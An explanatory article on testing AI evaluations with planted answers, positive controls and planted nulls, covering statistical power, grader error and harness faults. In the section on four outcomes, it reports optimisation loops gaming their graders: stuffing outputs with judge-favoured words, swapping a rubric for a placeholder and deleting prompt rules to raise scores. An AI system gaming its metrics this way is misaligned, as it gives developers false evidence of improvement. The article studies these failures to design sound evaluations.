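# Testing an evaluation on planted answers before trusting it where answers cannot be checked

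## What does it mean to test an evaluation on planted answers?

An evaluation is a test that scores an AI system's behaviour. Developers use these scores to decide whether a change improved the system, and some now let a program decide. Testing an evaluation on planted answers means first running it on cases where the tester set the answer and so knows it. These cases include tasks with a hidden correct answer, changes that are certain to help, and changes that are certain to do nothing. If the evaluation gets these right, its results elsewhere deserve some trust.

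Suppose a company sets an AI agent to improve a program that writes literature reviews. For three weeks the agent rewrites the program's instructions, a language model grades the reviews, and the agent keeps whichever version scores higher. After a few days the score stops rising. The agent may have run out of good ideas, or it may have produced several better versions that the grader scored the same as the old one. The company can't tell which happened, because the score is flat either way and there is no answer key for a good literature review.

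Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe a similar real case in *who evaluates the evaluator*, where they build agents that rewrite their own code. When they kept the evaluation fixed, a long search stalled because strong candidates all scored about the same. When they let the evaluation grow stricter as the agents improved, the search found a paper-writing agent whose papers a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the agent found with the fixed evaluation after a similar amount of search. The plateau was therefore probably not the limit of what the agents could do. This remains uncertain because the doubt about the first score also applies to the panel's verdicts, since its reviewers are AI too and one of them came from the same search.

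A score can also stop rising because the agent lacks information about what to try next, even if the agent is capable of improving and the test can measure the improvement. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes an agent that kept retraining a language model until progress stopped, with only the total score on a benchmark as feedback. A second loop used the same starting data and about as much new data, but also received a breakdown of the failures, harder items and related tasks. Its average over eight benchmarks reached 73.7 instead of 66.4. The same benchmarks were used for both loops, so they could have registered this gain in the first.

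### The terms

An *evaluation instrument* is everything that stands between a system and its score: the tasks, the software that runs them (the *harness*), the *grader* that marks each output, and the statistical rule that decides whether a difference between two scores counts. Faults in these parts can hide a real gain or create a false one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance and could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which the model acts), the same model scored 95%. The scaffold is part of the system,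 so the repairs to the instrument do not explain the whole 53-point gain, and Anthropic does not report how much each change contributed.

An *improvement loop* proposes changes to a system, scores them and keeps those that score better. For example, a coding agent might edit its own code, run a test suite and keep the version that passes more tests. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), every such loop depends on some signal that stands in for human judgment, and the quality of that signal limits how far the loop can improve the system.

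Coding is largely a *verifiable task* because programs can be run against tests that pass or fail. An *unverifiable task* is one whose results nobody can check reliably, with reasonable effort and expense, by the time somebody needs the score. For example, anyone can check a forecast about next year when next year comes, but that is too late for an improvement loop that has to choose between two forecasting programs tonight. Open-ended research is even harder to check. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for scientific discoveries in existing data, uses a single language model for scoring and offers the scores as feedback for improvement loops, but the comparison of that model with human experts is still only planned.

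*Planted ground truth* is a correct answer, defect or effect that the evaluator puts into a task and hides from the system and the grader. For example, an evaluator could swap two columns of the data in a sound statistical analysis, record which two, and ask an agent to review the analysis. The review is still open-ended, but a good one has to mention the swapped columns.

You can also plant a change instead of an answer. A *positive control* is a change known to help, such as giving a coding agent the error messages from its failed runs when it had been working without them. A *planted null* is a change known to have no effect, such as renaming a log file that the agent never opens. The simplest planted null is a *frozen control*, an unchanged system that goes through the same evaluation as the changed one. In each case, the effect must be known from a source other than the evaluation being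 tested, or the test is circular.

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of good outputs it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of bad outputs it rejects. (Someone who thinks of the grader as a detector of mistakes would swap the names.) If a grader accepts 90 of 100 correct proofs and rejects 60 of 100 proofs with a planted mistake, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 60%. Neither number means much alone, since a grader that accepts everything has perfect sensitivity. The grader's errors also make real gains look smaller. When a system improves from 50% correct proofs to 60%, this grader's acceptance rate rises only from 65% to 70%.

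Testing an evaluation on planted answers is calibration in the sense of checking a scale by putting a known weight on it and reading the dial. Machine-learning researchers more often use the word for a model's stated confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model can be well calibrated in this sense even if the evaluation used to test it is worthless. People also speak of calibrating a model judge (a language model used as a grader) when they adjust it until its marks agree with those of human experts. A run on planted answers measures the evaluation as it stands, without adjusting it.

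### The rule from clinical trials

Drug regulators set out the logic in July 2000, when the International Conference on Harmonisation, which prepares common guidance for regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States, endorsed a guideline on control groups. The US Food and Drug Administration published the American edition, *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, in 2001. The central term in E10 is *assay sensitivity*, a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

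Suppose a trial compares a new drug with a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same. If the patients on the drug do better, E10 accepts that result as demonstrating that the trial could detect a difference. If they do no better, the result alone does not show whether the drug is ineffective or the trial could not have detected its effect. E10 lists ordinary reasons a trial might miss a working drug's effect: patients skip their pills, take another medicine that interferes, never had the disease, or would have recovered anyway, leaving the drug nothing to improve.

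A trial that compares the new drug only with an established one has an even worse problem. If the two drugs produce similar results, both may have worked or neither may have, and a poor enough trial will make a useless drug look as good as a proven one. The same problem arises when a company wants to show that its drug does *not* cause some side effect. According to the FDA text, such a trial should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause it. A safety test that finds no bad behaviour in an AI model has this problem too.

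The remedy is a trial with three groups of patients, who receive the new drug, a drug already known to work, or a placebo. The known drug is the positive control, and the placebo does the job of a planted null. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new drug does not, the trial was able to pick out a working drug, and the failure counts against the new one. If neither beats the placebo, the trial itself is in doubt. (Researchers who leave out the placebo have to argue from past trials instead, and E10 accepts that only where the designs are closely alike.)

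According to E10, effective drugs for depression often fail to beat a placebo. In *Effect of Hypericum perforatum (St John's Wort) in Major Depressive Disorder*, the Hypericum Depression Trial Study Group (2002) gave 340 outpatients St John's wort, the antidepressant sertraline or a placebo for eight weeks. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 8.7 points with St John's wort, 9.2 with the placebo and 10.5 with sertraline. Neither treatment differed significantly from the placebo on that scale or on the other main measure. The group had included sertraline to check that the trial could detect an effective drug, and the trial failed that check.

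The study group also considered what people would have concluded from a trial with only two of the three groups. Without the placebo, the herb could easily have seemed as effective as sertraline. Without sertraline, the result would have looked like evidence that the herb does not work. The three-group result supports neither conclusion. Sertraline did beat the placebo on a secondary measure, the clinicians' overall rating of improvement, while the herb did not beat it on any measure. The trial had also enrolled enough patients to detect a standardised effect of 0.40 or more, but sertraline's effect on the depression scale was 0.24, in line with earlier reports for antidepressants. A positive control will fail fairly often if its effect is smaller than the trial was designed to detect, and established antidepressants fail to beat placebo in up to 35% of trials.

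Part of E10's reasoning needs more care when applied to AI. The rule that a found difference proves a trial's sensitivity assumes that the difference is real. In a drug trial, random assignment and blinding remove most of the other explanations and leave mainly chance. An improvement loop has no comparable protection. It tries many changes and keeps those that score well, including any that appeal to the grader without being real improvements. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy against hidden answers stayed the same. The hidden answers showed that the judge's rising score was not evidence that it could detect an improvement. Such checks are far from universal. Of the 90 studies of self-improving systems the paper examined, 60% reported results on tasks that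 had played no part in selecting changes.

### Four possible outcomes

An evaluation therefore needs both controls, a known improvement and a known null. It can get each one right or wrong, which gives four combinations. How informative the evaluation is in each case depends on two rates. The first, *d*, is how often it shows a gain when there is one of the planted size. The second, *f*, is how often it shows a gain when there is none. A measured gain multiplies the odds that a change really helped by *d*/*f*, and a flat result multiplies them by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). The table uses invented rates and assumes an even chance that the next change is a real improvement of the planted size.

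| Outcome of the two controls | *d* and *f* | Chance of a real gain after a rise | Chance of a real gain after a flat score | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right: the improvement registers, the null stays flat | 80%, 5% | 94% | 17% | A rise is good evidence. A flat score is fair evidence against a gain of the planted size, but smaller gains remain possible. |
| Gain missed: both stay flat | 10%, 5% | 67% | 49% | A flat score is worth almost nothing, and a rise less than it seems. |
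| Null flagged: both register as gains | 80%, 60% | 57% | 33% | A rise is worth little. A flat score is some evidence against a gain. |
| Both wrong: the improvement stays flat, the null registers | 10%, 60% | 14% | 69% | The score points the wrong way. Repair the instrument before using it. |

For the blunt instrument in the second row, a gain of the planted size makes a rise only twice as likely as it would be with no gain. A rise deserves more trust if the new gain is larger than the planted one. Estimating *d* and *f* well enough to place an instrument in the table requires repeated runs of each control, since a single run can come out right by luck.

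It is easy to find evaluations that missed a real improvement. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's tests consisted of one-shot coding tasks, while the model had improved on longer ones. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that if a benchmark has no items in the range of difficulty where a system improved, it can miss the improvement no matter how many times it is run. A bug in the scoring code can also hide an improvement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on loops that rewrote prompts for contract review and code assessment, describes a revised prompt that made an agent return its findings as a list. The findings were correct, but the scoring script crashed on the list. Depending on the harness, the run either halted or gave the new version 0%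 and discarded it.

Wahi also gives examples for the other rows. In one loop, the optimiser filled the agent's explanations with words that the model judge scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not improve. In another loop, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The harness could not parse the judge's output, so it filled in a 3 for every rating. Human ratings happened to be closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the placeholder rubric. The closest example to the bottom row came from a software fault that had labelled some contracts that contained violations as compliant. An agent lost marks for correctly reporting missing tax clauses, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt to raise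 the score.

These are one engineer's reports on in-house systems, with test suites of 9 to 100 cases, and they don't show how common such faults are elsewhere. But some of the faults would have been easy to catch. A planted null, in which the same findings and reasons are given in different words, would have been enough to reveal that the judge favoured certain vocabulary if it had been scored once before the loop started.

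## Why does a flat score not show that nothing improved?

A score is flat when the difference between the new version's score and the old one's is too small to count as a gain under the evaluation's statistical rule. At least five situations produce a flat score, and a lack of improvement is only one of them.

| Cause | What happens | Trace in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| No gain | The change does not make the system better. | Item results flip in both directions in similar numbers, as they can when an unchanged system runs twice. |
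| Too few items | The gain is real, but chance variation in a small sample covers it. | Often none. The number of items and the rate of disagreement do show how large a gain the run could miss. |
| Ceiling or floor | Every version solves nearly all the items, or almost none. | Most items have the same result for every version. |
| Blurring grader | Wrong verdicts cancel part of the gain. | Random errors show up when the grader marks the same output twice. Consistent errors leave no trace. |
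| Change never arrives | The harness runs the old version, ignores the new setting or throws away what the change produced. | Outputs may match the old version's word for word, or differ from them no more than two runs of the old version do. |

The hardest explanations to tell apart are that the change did nothing and that the evaluation has too few items to detect a gain. Suppose an evaluation has 100 items and the two versions get different results on ten of them. If the change did nothing, the new version should fix about five items and break about five by chance. If the change raised true accuracy by 3 points, the expected split is 6.5 fixed and 3.5 broken. An observed split of six fixed and four broken would fit both explanations, so the count alone might not distinguish them. Reading the ten transcripts can help if the change visibly affected the six fixed items.

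### How many items does a small gain need?

When both versions attempt the same items, you can give each item +1 if only the new version gets it right, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 if they agree. The average of these numbers is the measured gain. Write *q* for the share of items on which the versions differ and *D* for the true gain. The square of each number is 1 where the versions differ and 0 elsewhere, so the average square is *q*. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which here is *q* − *D*², and averaging over *n* independent items divides it by *n*:

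variance of the measured gain = (*q* − *D*²)/*n*

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the same formula to loops in which language models rewrite their own instructions. Items on which two versions agree don't help determine which is better. If the versions differ on 20 items of a 1,000-item benchmark, the comparison depends on those 20.

If the true gain is 3 points (*D* = 0.03) and the versions differ on 10% of items (*q* = 0.10), then *q* − *D*² is 0.0991. With 100 items, the variance is 0.000991, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.0315, or 3.15 points. A one-sided test at the 5% level counts a gain only if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which is 5.2 points. The measured gain exceeds this threshold in about 24% of runs, and this percentage is the evaluation's *power* for a 3-point gain.

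For 80% power, the true gain has to lie 0.842 standard errors above the threshold, or 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors above zero. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.487² × 0.0991 / 0.03² ≈ 680 items.

Solving the same equation for *D* gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true gain that the evaluation detects with 80% power. With 100 items, it is about 7.6 points. Pairing already greatly reduces the number of items needed. If each version had its own random set of items and the old version was right 60% of the time, each set would need about 3,250 items.

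The 24% is a little too high because it assumes the measured gain is normally distributed. With only about ten items on which the results disagree, an exact test, which counts the possible splits, detects the gain in about 15% of runs. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* warns that error bars from the normal approximation usually greatly understate uncertainty on small benchmarks.

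*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of reliability in AI agents, reports this problem in its own evaluation of 60 tasks per benchmark. Its exact two-sided test needed at least six tasks to change in the same direction, so no measured gain below 10 points could be statistically significant. If a change fixed 3% of tasks and broke none, the test would have detected it less than 1% of the time, and reaching 80% power would have required 280 tasks. This is fewer than 680 because a change that breaks nothing produces fewer disagreements.

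The rate of disagreement varies widely between comparisons, even on one benchmark. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) found that giving extra evidence to systems that answer questions about long videos changed only 2.5 to 7.5% of their answers. Choosing different frames changed more, so a 3-point gain from added evidence was better supported than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection on the same number of questions. Hu and Tang measured variances of roughly 0.03 to 0.2 per item. At those variances, detecting a 3-point gain with 80% power takes about 210 to 1,370 items.

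Many evaluations are smaller than this. Leading tests of AI agents often have fewer than 1,000 questions, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, has fewer than 100 (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Large tests can also be too small to reliably detect the gaps people see in their scores. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were too small for the test to detect with 80% power. When the calculation allowed for similarities among questions on the same subject, the number rose to six.

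Kotawala also describes an easy mistake that leaves an evaluation at about half the size it needs. Several common calculators return the sample size for two separate groups. In one example, applying the usual correction for paired data to that number gives 515 items, when the right answer is 1,028.

Collecting several answers per item can partly make up for having too few items. Two versions may disagree on an item partly because a language model is random and may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Averaging several attempts per item reduces this randomness. In a worked example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a test of 198 questions has a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The paired difference was 1.7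 standard errors with one answer per problem and 3.5 after averaging over five neighbouring checkpoints of each run.

More attempts can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks, however. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) had language models perform 36 code-editing tasks 13 times each. The repetitions were so alike that 13 of them provided only as much information as one to about five independent tasks, depending on the model and the outcome. For one model, a change in wording appeared to raise correctness by 27.6 points, but the minimum detectable effect for that comparison was 34.9 points, so the study could neither show nor rule out a 27.6-point effect.

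Related questions cause the same problem. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, tripled when the calculation accounted for shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, the 680-item test above detects the 3-point gain in about 66% of runs instead of 80%, and raises a false alarm in about 21% instead of 5%.

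### What do grading errors add?

So far the grader has made no mistakes. Now suppose it has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, so that it accepts 80% of good outputs and, wrongly, 30% of bad ones. If *p* is the true share of good outputs, the grader's acceptance rate is

0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

The 0.5 is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and every true gain shrinks by this factor, so a 3-point gain becomes an expected gain of 1.5 points. The average score does not show this shrinkage. If a system is right 60% of the time, this grader accepts exactly 60% of its outputs, because it wrongly rejects 12 in 100 and wrongly accepts another 12.

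Halving the gain would by itself quadruple the number of items needed. The grader's errors also create disagreements, since it may accept one of two good answers and reject the other. The next table shows the combined effect for a starting accuracy of 60%, assuming the grader errs independently on each output.

| True quality of the two outputs | Share of items | Chance that the verdicts differ | Contribution to *q* |
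|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 56.5% | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 | 0.181 |
| Both bad | 33.5% | 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.141 |
| One good, one bad | 10% | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 | 0.062 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.384 |

The measured disagreement rate is now 38% instead of 10%, and most of it comes from pairs of outputs of equal quality. The number of items for 80% power becomes

*n* = 2.487² × (0.3835 − 0.015²) / 0.015² ≈ 10,500.

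A grader that is right about three quarters of the time raises the number of items needed more than fifteenfold. This figure rests on the pessimistic assumption that the grader's errors on the two versions' outputs are independent. A model judge that is biased against a certain style of answer will often reject both versions' outputs for the same reason, and such errors cancel in the comparison. In the best case, where two good or two bad outputs always receive the same verdict, about 1,700 items would be enough.

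The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the grader treats both versions alike. If the new version's good answers look slightly less familiar and the grader accepts 77.6% of them instead of 80%, the overall acceptance rate is 60% for both versions. The expected gain is then zero, and adding items will not reveal the improvement.

### How much does a flat result count?

In the table of the two controls, a flat result multiplied the odds of a real gain by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), where *d* is the power and *f* is the false-alarm rate. With 24% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the factor is 0.76/0.95 = 0.80, so someone who gave the change a 50% chance of helping before the run should give it a 44% chance afterwards. With 95% power and the same false-alarm rate, the factor is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and the chance falls to 5%. The table shows both graders, again for a 3-point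 gain and even starting odds.

| Items | Power, perfect grader | Chance of a real gain after a flat result | Power, noisy grader | Chance of a real gain after a flat result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 44% | 8% | 49% |
| 300 | 50% | 34% | 11% | 48% |
| 680 | 80% | 17% | 16% | 47% |
| 1,190 | 95% | 5% | 21% | 45% |
| 10,500 | over 99% | under 1% | 80% | 17% |

With the noisy grader, a team could pay for 1,190 items, see no gain and have learned almost nothing.

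These chances apply to a gain of the stated size, and smaller gains are more likely to go undetected. The size has to be chosen before the run, for example as the smallest gain worth having. Putting the measured gain into the formula afterwards adds no information. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* notes that comparing a tested effect with its minimum detectable effect only restates the test's p-value.

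Before any test, a proposed change is often more likely than not to bring no improvement. In Hu and Tang's experiments, once a model had made a first rewrite of its instructions, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites were improvements. If one proposal in five is a real 3-point gain, a flat result on 100 items with a perfect grader lowers the chance that a given proposal is such a gain from 20% to 17%. That chance is low almost entirely because it was already low before the test.

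Improvement loops usually skip the significance test and keep whatever scores higher. On the same 100 items with a perfect grader, this rule keeps a 3-point improvement about 78% of the time and a worthless change of the same kind about 44% of the time. If the score is flat or falls, there is still a 28% chance that the change was good. That is lower than the 44% chance with the significance test, but the loop regularly accepts false gains.

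If the loop does apply the 5% test, it can miss several real improvements in a row. Suppose the agent that rewrites the literature-review program proposes five changes over three weeks, each of which would add 3 points. If the tests are independent, a 100-item evaluation misses all five about a quarter of the time with a perfect grader and about two thirds of the time with the noisy grader.

### When the gain never reaches the score

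All of these calculations assume that a better system can earn a higher score, which a ceiling prevents. ARC Prize's *Results* lists five models from October and November 2026 that all scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, one of its puzzle benchmarks for AI. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the same five ranged from 91.3% to 95.8%. Anyone who had only the older test would have seen no difference between them.

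The harness can create or remove a ceiling on scores. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the highest reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with an adapted one. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize regards the two scores as answers to different questions and publishes both.

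The same results show how a harness can hide an improvement. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from none to the maximum lifted its score from 35.2% to 62.7% on the standard harness. On the adapted harness, the same change lifted the score from 96.7% to 98.6%. A developer who saw only the adapted harness scores might conclude that extra reasoning hardly matters.

A score can also stay flat because the harness discards what the improvement depends on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% in OpenAI's own setup, which kept the reasoning and condensed the history. If OpenAI had improved the model's use of its earlier reasoning, the official score could hardly have shown it.

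Those differences come from design choices that the testers knew about, but harnesses also contain faults. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified 16,560 problem reports and requests from users and developers of 57 open-source harnesses. Missing features accounted for 24.3% of them, poor documentation for 20.3%, and missing checks on inputs, outputs or internal states for 17.2%. Code that runs but computes a wrong result accounted for 8.3% overall, but it was the largest group among the reports about scoring, at 25.9%.

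Several of the scoring faults they describe could produce a flat line:

- A function in Hugging Face's Evaluate library was meant to measure how well a predicted region of an image overlaps the true one. Its formula left out areas that the system had marked wrongly. A system that learned to mark fewer wrong areas would have gained nothing.
- COMET, a program that scores translations, accepted a setting called "sparsemax", but two of its model types ignored it and used the default. Anyone who compared the two settings on those models was comparing the default with itself.
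- A bug in the widely used LM Eval harness gave one model scores near 1.0, the maximum, on every summarisation task in a benchmark, which left no room for a better model.

None of these faults stopped the program or raised an error. In the COMET case the configuration file looked right, and only the outputs could have revealed the fault. A user found the summarisation bug by comparing the scores with published results.

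The 8.3% does not measure how common silent faults are, because a fault that nobody notices never gets reported. The study also counted reports without weighing their severity. Its survey of features found that only 22.8% of the harnesses could attach any measure of uncertainty to a score, and 8.8% could warn of a drop between runs. Most users have to work out for themselves whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

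People's incentive to look for such faults depends on the result they hope for. The FDA guideline on control groups observes that researchers who want to show that a drug works have good reason to run a careful trial, because most errors make a difference harder to see. The incentive can be much weaker when the aim is to show that two treatments are equally good. A company that wants to show that a cheaper version of its model is as good as the expensive one likewise has less incentive to be careful, since a sloppy evaluation helps its case.

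A power calculation does not account for faults that keep a gain from reaching the score. Suppose an evaluation has 95% power on paper, but there is a 20% chance of such a fault. The real power is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%, and a flat result leaves a 19% chance of a real gain instead of 5%. Even an unlimited number of test items would lower that chance only to about 17%, because the remaining doubt is about the harness. A positive control sent through the same harness addresses that doubt.

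## How is a task with a hidden answer built and kept hidden?

The five common ways to plant an answer differ mainly in how easily the answer leaks and in whether they can test a whole improvement loop or only its grader.

### Choose the answer, then build the problem

Suppose an evaluator decides that fertiliser B adds 4 kg to the yield of a plot. She writes a program that simulates 400 plots, adds 4 kg to the yields of the half that get B, adds random variation to every yield, and saves the table. An agent gets the table and has to find out how much B adds. The evaluator must decide beforehand what counts as correct, because chance may make the average difference in this table 3.7 kg. The answer is 3.7 if the question is about the table, but if it is about the fertiliser, a good answer is 3.7 with a margin of error that includes 4.

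In *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), Bentham and Srikumar generate whole research projects this way. A number called the *seed* fixes every random choice in a project, so the same seed always gives the same project. The seed determines which of 780 subfields of science the project belongs to. A small language model, Qwen3 4B Instruct, then invents a study, lays out its folders, and writes the Python functions that compute the outcomes from the experimental conditions. A program fills the files with data, and a question generator with access to all of this writes the questions and computes the answers. One question requires finding the median amount of glucose left in samples with a certain date, temperature and acidity range.

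Some questions have no answer, for instance because no sample meets the conditions. It is hard to guarantee that a question about a published study has no answer, but here it follows from how the data was produced. GPT-5.4, the best of the five models tested, answered 49.2% of all questions correctly.

The planted answer can also be an arbitrary house rule, which an agent cannot work out through skill alone. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), Tian, Li and colleagues gave an agent calculations that depend on a short document containing, for example, a rule to divide by 235 instead of 240. Over 15 tasks with five attempts each, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 68% of the time with the document and never without it. Giving the agent the document therefore serves as a positive control.

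### Damage sound work

The evaluator starts with correct work, introduces an error, records the change, confirms that it makes the work wrong, and hands over the altered version. For example, she might flip a sign in the fourth line of a correct proof and check that the conclusion no longer follows.

Confirming that a planted bug lowers performance matters because some edits that look harmful are not. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent insert bugs into 222 working machine-learning repositories, wherever it found a plausible place for one. A separate step identified which edits lowered performance. Another agent then has to repair the damaged code without seeing the original or any description of the bugs. Its grade depends on how much performance its repair recovers and on a review of the code.

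All this assumes that the original had no bugs of its own. If it did, a correct report of one would look like a false alarm, because the bug isn't in the answer key. Somebody has to check unexpected reports by hand before they count against the agent.

### Put a law into a simulator

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, start from a simulated room with balls, boxes and ordinary physics. Their system changes one law and records which objects the change affects, under what conditions and how strongly. Automated tests confirm that the room behaves as the changed law requires. A language model then explores the room by pushing and throwing things and building instruments, without a task and without a hint that anything is odd. In one room, two balls rise whenever they are close together. In another, a steady force drives a red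 ball north, and any push or throw switches the force off for ten time steps. (One of the 15 rooms has unaltered physics, as a check on false discoveries.)

The British research funding agency ARIA has a similar test with several hidden rules. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), Rowstron and Chadha describe five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five rules that contradict real-world science. Their agent, Albert, proposes hypotheses, picks one, tests it with three to six simulated instruments, and repeats this for up to 24 hours. It then submits a theory, and Gemini and GPT models vote on how many of the rules it contains. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two, but in the causal world Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one.

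The scoring is generous in one respect, because it does not penalize wrong rules. An agent that finds three rules and invents two gets the same score as one that finds three and invents none. Rowstron and Chadha also report the best of three runs in each world, which is higher than a typical run's score.

In a second ARIA test, the agent tries to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material. The agent's measurements contain noise, but the final score uses the simulator's exact value. This helps in studying improvement loops, because the evaluator can see both the gain the agent measured and the gain it really made.

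Invented worlds can be quite unlike real science. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to it by adding a plausible new term to a published formula, fitting the constants to real measurements and imitating the noise in them. For example, one hidden law extends a formula for earthquake shaking with a term for the energy the ground absorbs over distance.

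### Withhold an answer that already exists

To build such a task, the evaluator picks a problem that somebody has already solved, recreates the situation before it was solved, removes the solution, and compares the agent's answer with that solution. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, uses two benchmarks of this kind. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a program's code from before programmers fixed a bug, and the agent has to fix the bug. Cybench uses challenges from past hacking contests, where the solver has to obtain a secret string called a flag.

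Such tasks are realistic, and nobody has to invent the problem or the answer. But the answer exists outside the evaluator's control, usually on the internet.

### Worsen a system whose repair is known

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, broke trained vision models in ways that can happen when engineers move a model from one system to another. For example, they rotated every incoming image by 90 degrees, or flipped the small grids of weights with which a model detects patterns. An AI agent had to decide whether anything was wrong and repair the model by editing its weights. The score is the share of the lost performance that comes back:

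recovery = (score after repair − damaged score) / (original score − damaged score)

If the damage lowers a score from 80 to 50 and the repair raises it to 74, the recovery is 24/30 = 0.8, the level at which Li and colleagues count a model as repaired. Their agent repaired 123 of 162 damaged models and left all 21 undamaged ones alone.

The same idea works for the literature-review program described earlier. A researcher deletes the instruction to check each citation against its source, confirms by hand that the program now makes more citation errors, and starts the loop from this version. If the score stays flat, the researcher restores the instruction and reruns the evaluation enough times to rule out bad luck. This positive control shows whether the agent or the evaluation caused the flat score.

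### Testing the loop or only the grader

An evaluator needs only outputs of known quality to test a grader, but testing a whole loop also requires an improvement that the loop could find by itself.

| Construction | Whole loop | Grader alone |
|---|---|---|
| Answer chosen first | Suitable if practice or better tools help a system find such answers | Suitable: the grader gets some answers that match the key and some that don't |
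| Defect in sound work | Suitable only if the loop improves a reviewer or a debugger | The most direct test |
| Law in a simulator | Suitable, and also tests the choice of experiments | Possible with specially written reports |
| Existing answer withheld | Risky, because a loop has many chances to find the answer elsewhere | Suitable |
| Worsened system | The best fit, since a better version certainly exists | Weak: the undamaged system is better on average, but not in every output |

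How to test a grader with inserted errors is a large subject of its own, and a later section covers it.

### What a valid planted task needs

The system must be able to reach the answer, or a flat score is uninformative. Li and colleagues built a repair for every type of fault from their own knowledge of the damage. These repairs recovered the lost performance to within 1%, except for one fault on one model, where the repair recovered 93%. But an agent may not be able to find a repair that exists. When they shuffled the 256 input channels of a layer, every shuffle had an exact repair, yet the agent could not reliably work out the order. When they reset certain stored statistics, only the original values would have restored the model exactly, and the agent did not have them.

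The score should also be able to rise in small steps. Yang and colleagues count a discovery only if a report states the law correctly and the model's experiments support everything in the report. GPT-6 Astra managed this in 16.7% of runs and the other 11 models never did. Among those 11, Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in none. A loop that taught Gemini 3.7 Flash to identify laws as often as Claude Opus 5 might therefore have left its discovery rate at zero. Huang and colleagues instead give partial credit on five levels, including 0.5 for the published formula without the new terms and 0.75 for a formula with most of them.

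Different correct answers must earn the same credit. Yang and colleagues accept a mechanism other than the planted one if it predicts the same observations in every experiment the model could have run. Li and colleagues score only how well the edited model performs, not whether the agent's edits match their own repair.

Finally, the planted task has to go through the same code, grader and decision rule as the real one. Brown's *Testing the LIGO Inspiral Analysis with Hardware Injections* describes two ways physicists did this at LIGO, a pair of American detectors for gravitational waves (tiny distortions of space-time caused by events such as merging black holes). A *software injection* adds a simulated signal to data the detector has already recorded. Analysts can repeat this as often as they like and measure the share of signals they find. A *hardware injection* makes the detector behave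 as if a wave were passing, so the signal goes through the instrument, its calibration and the entire analysis.

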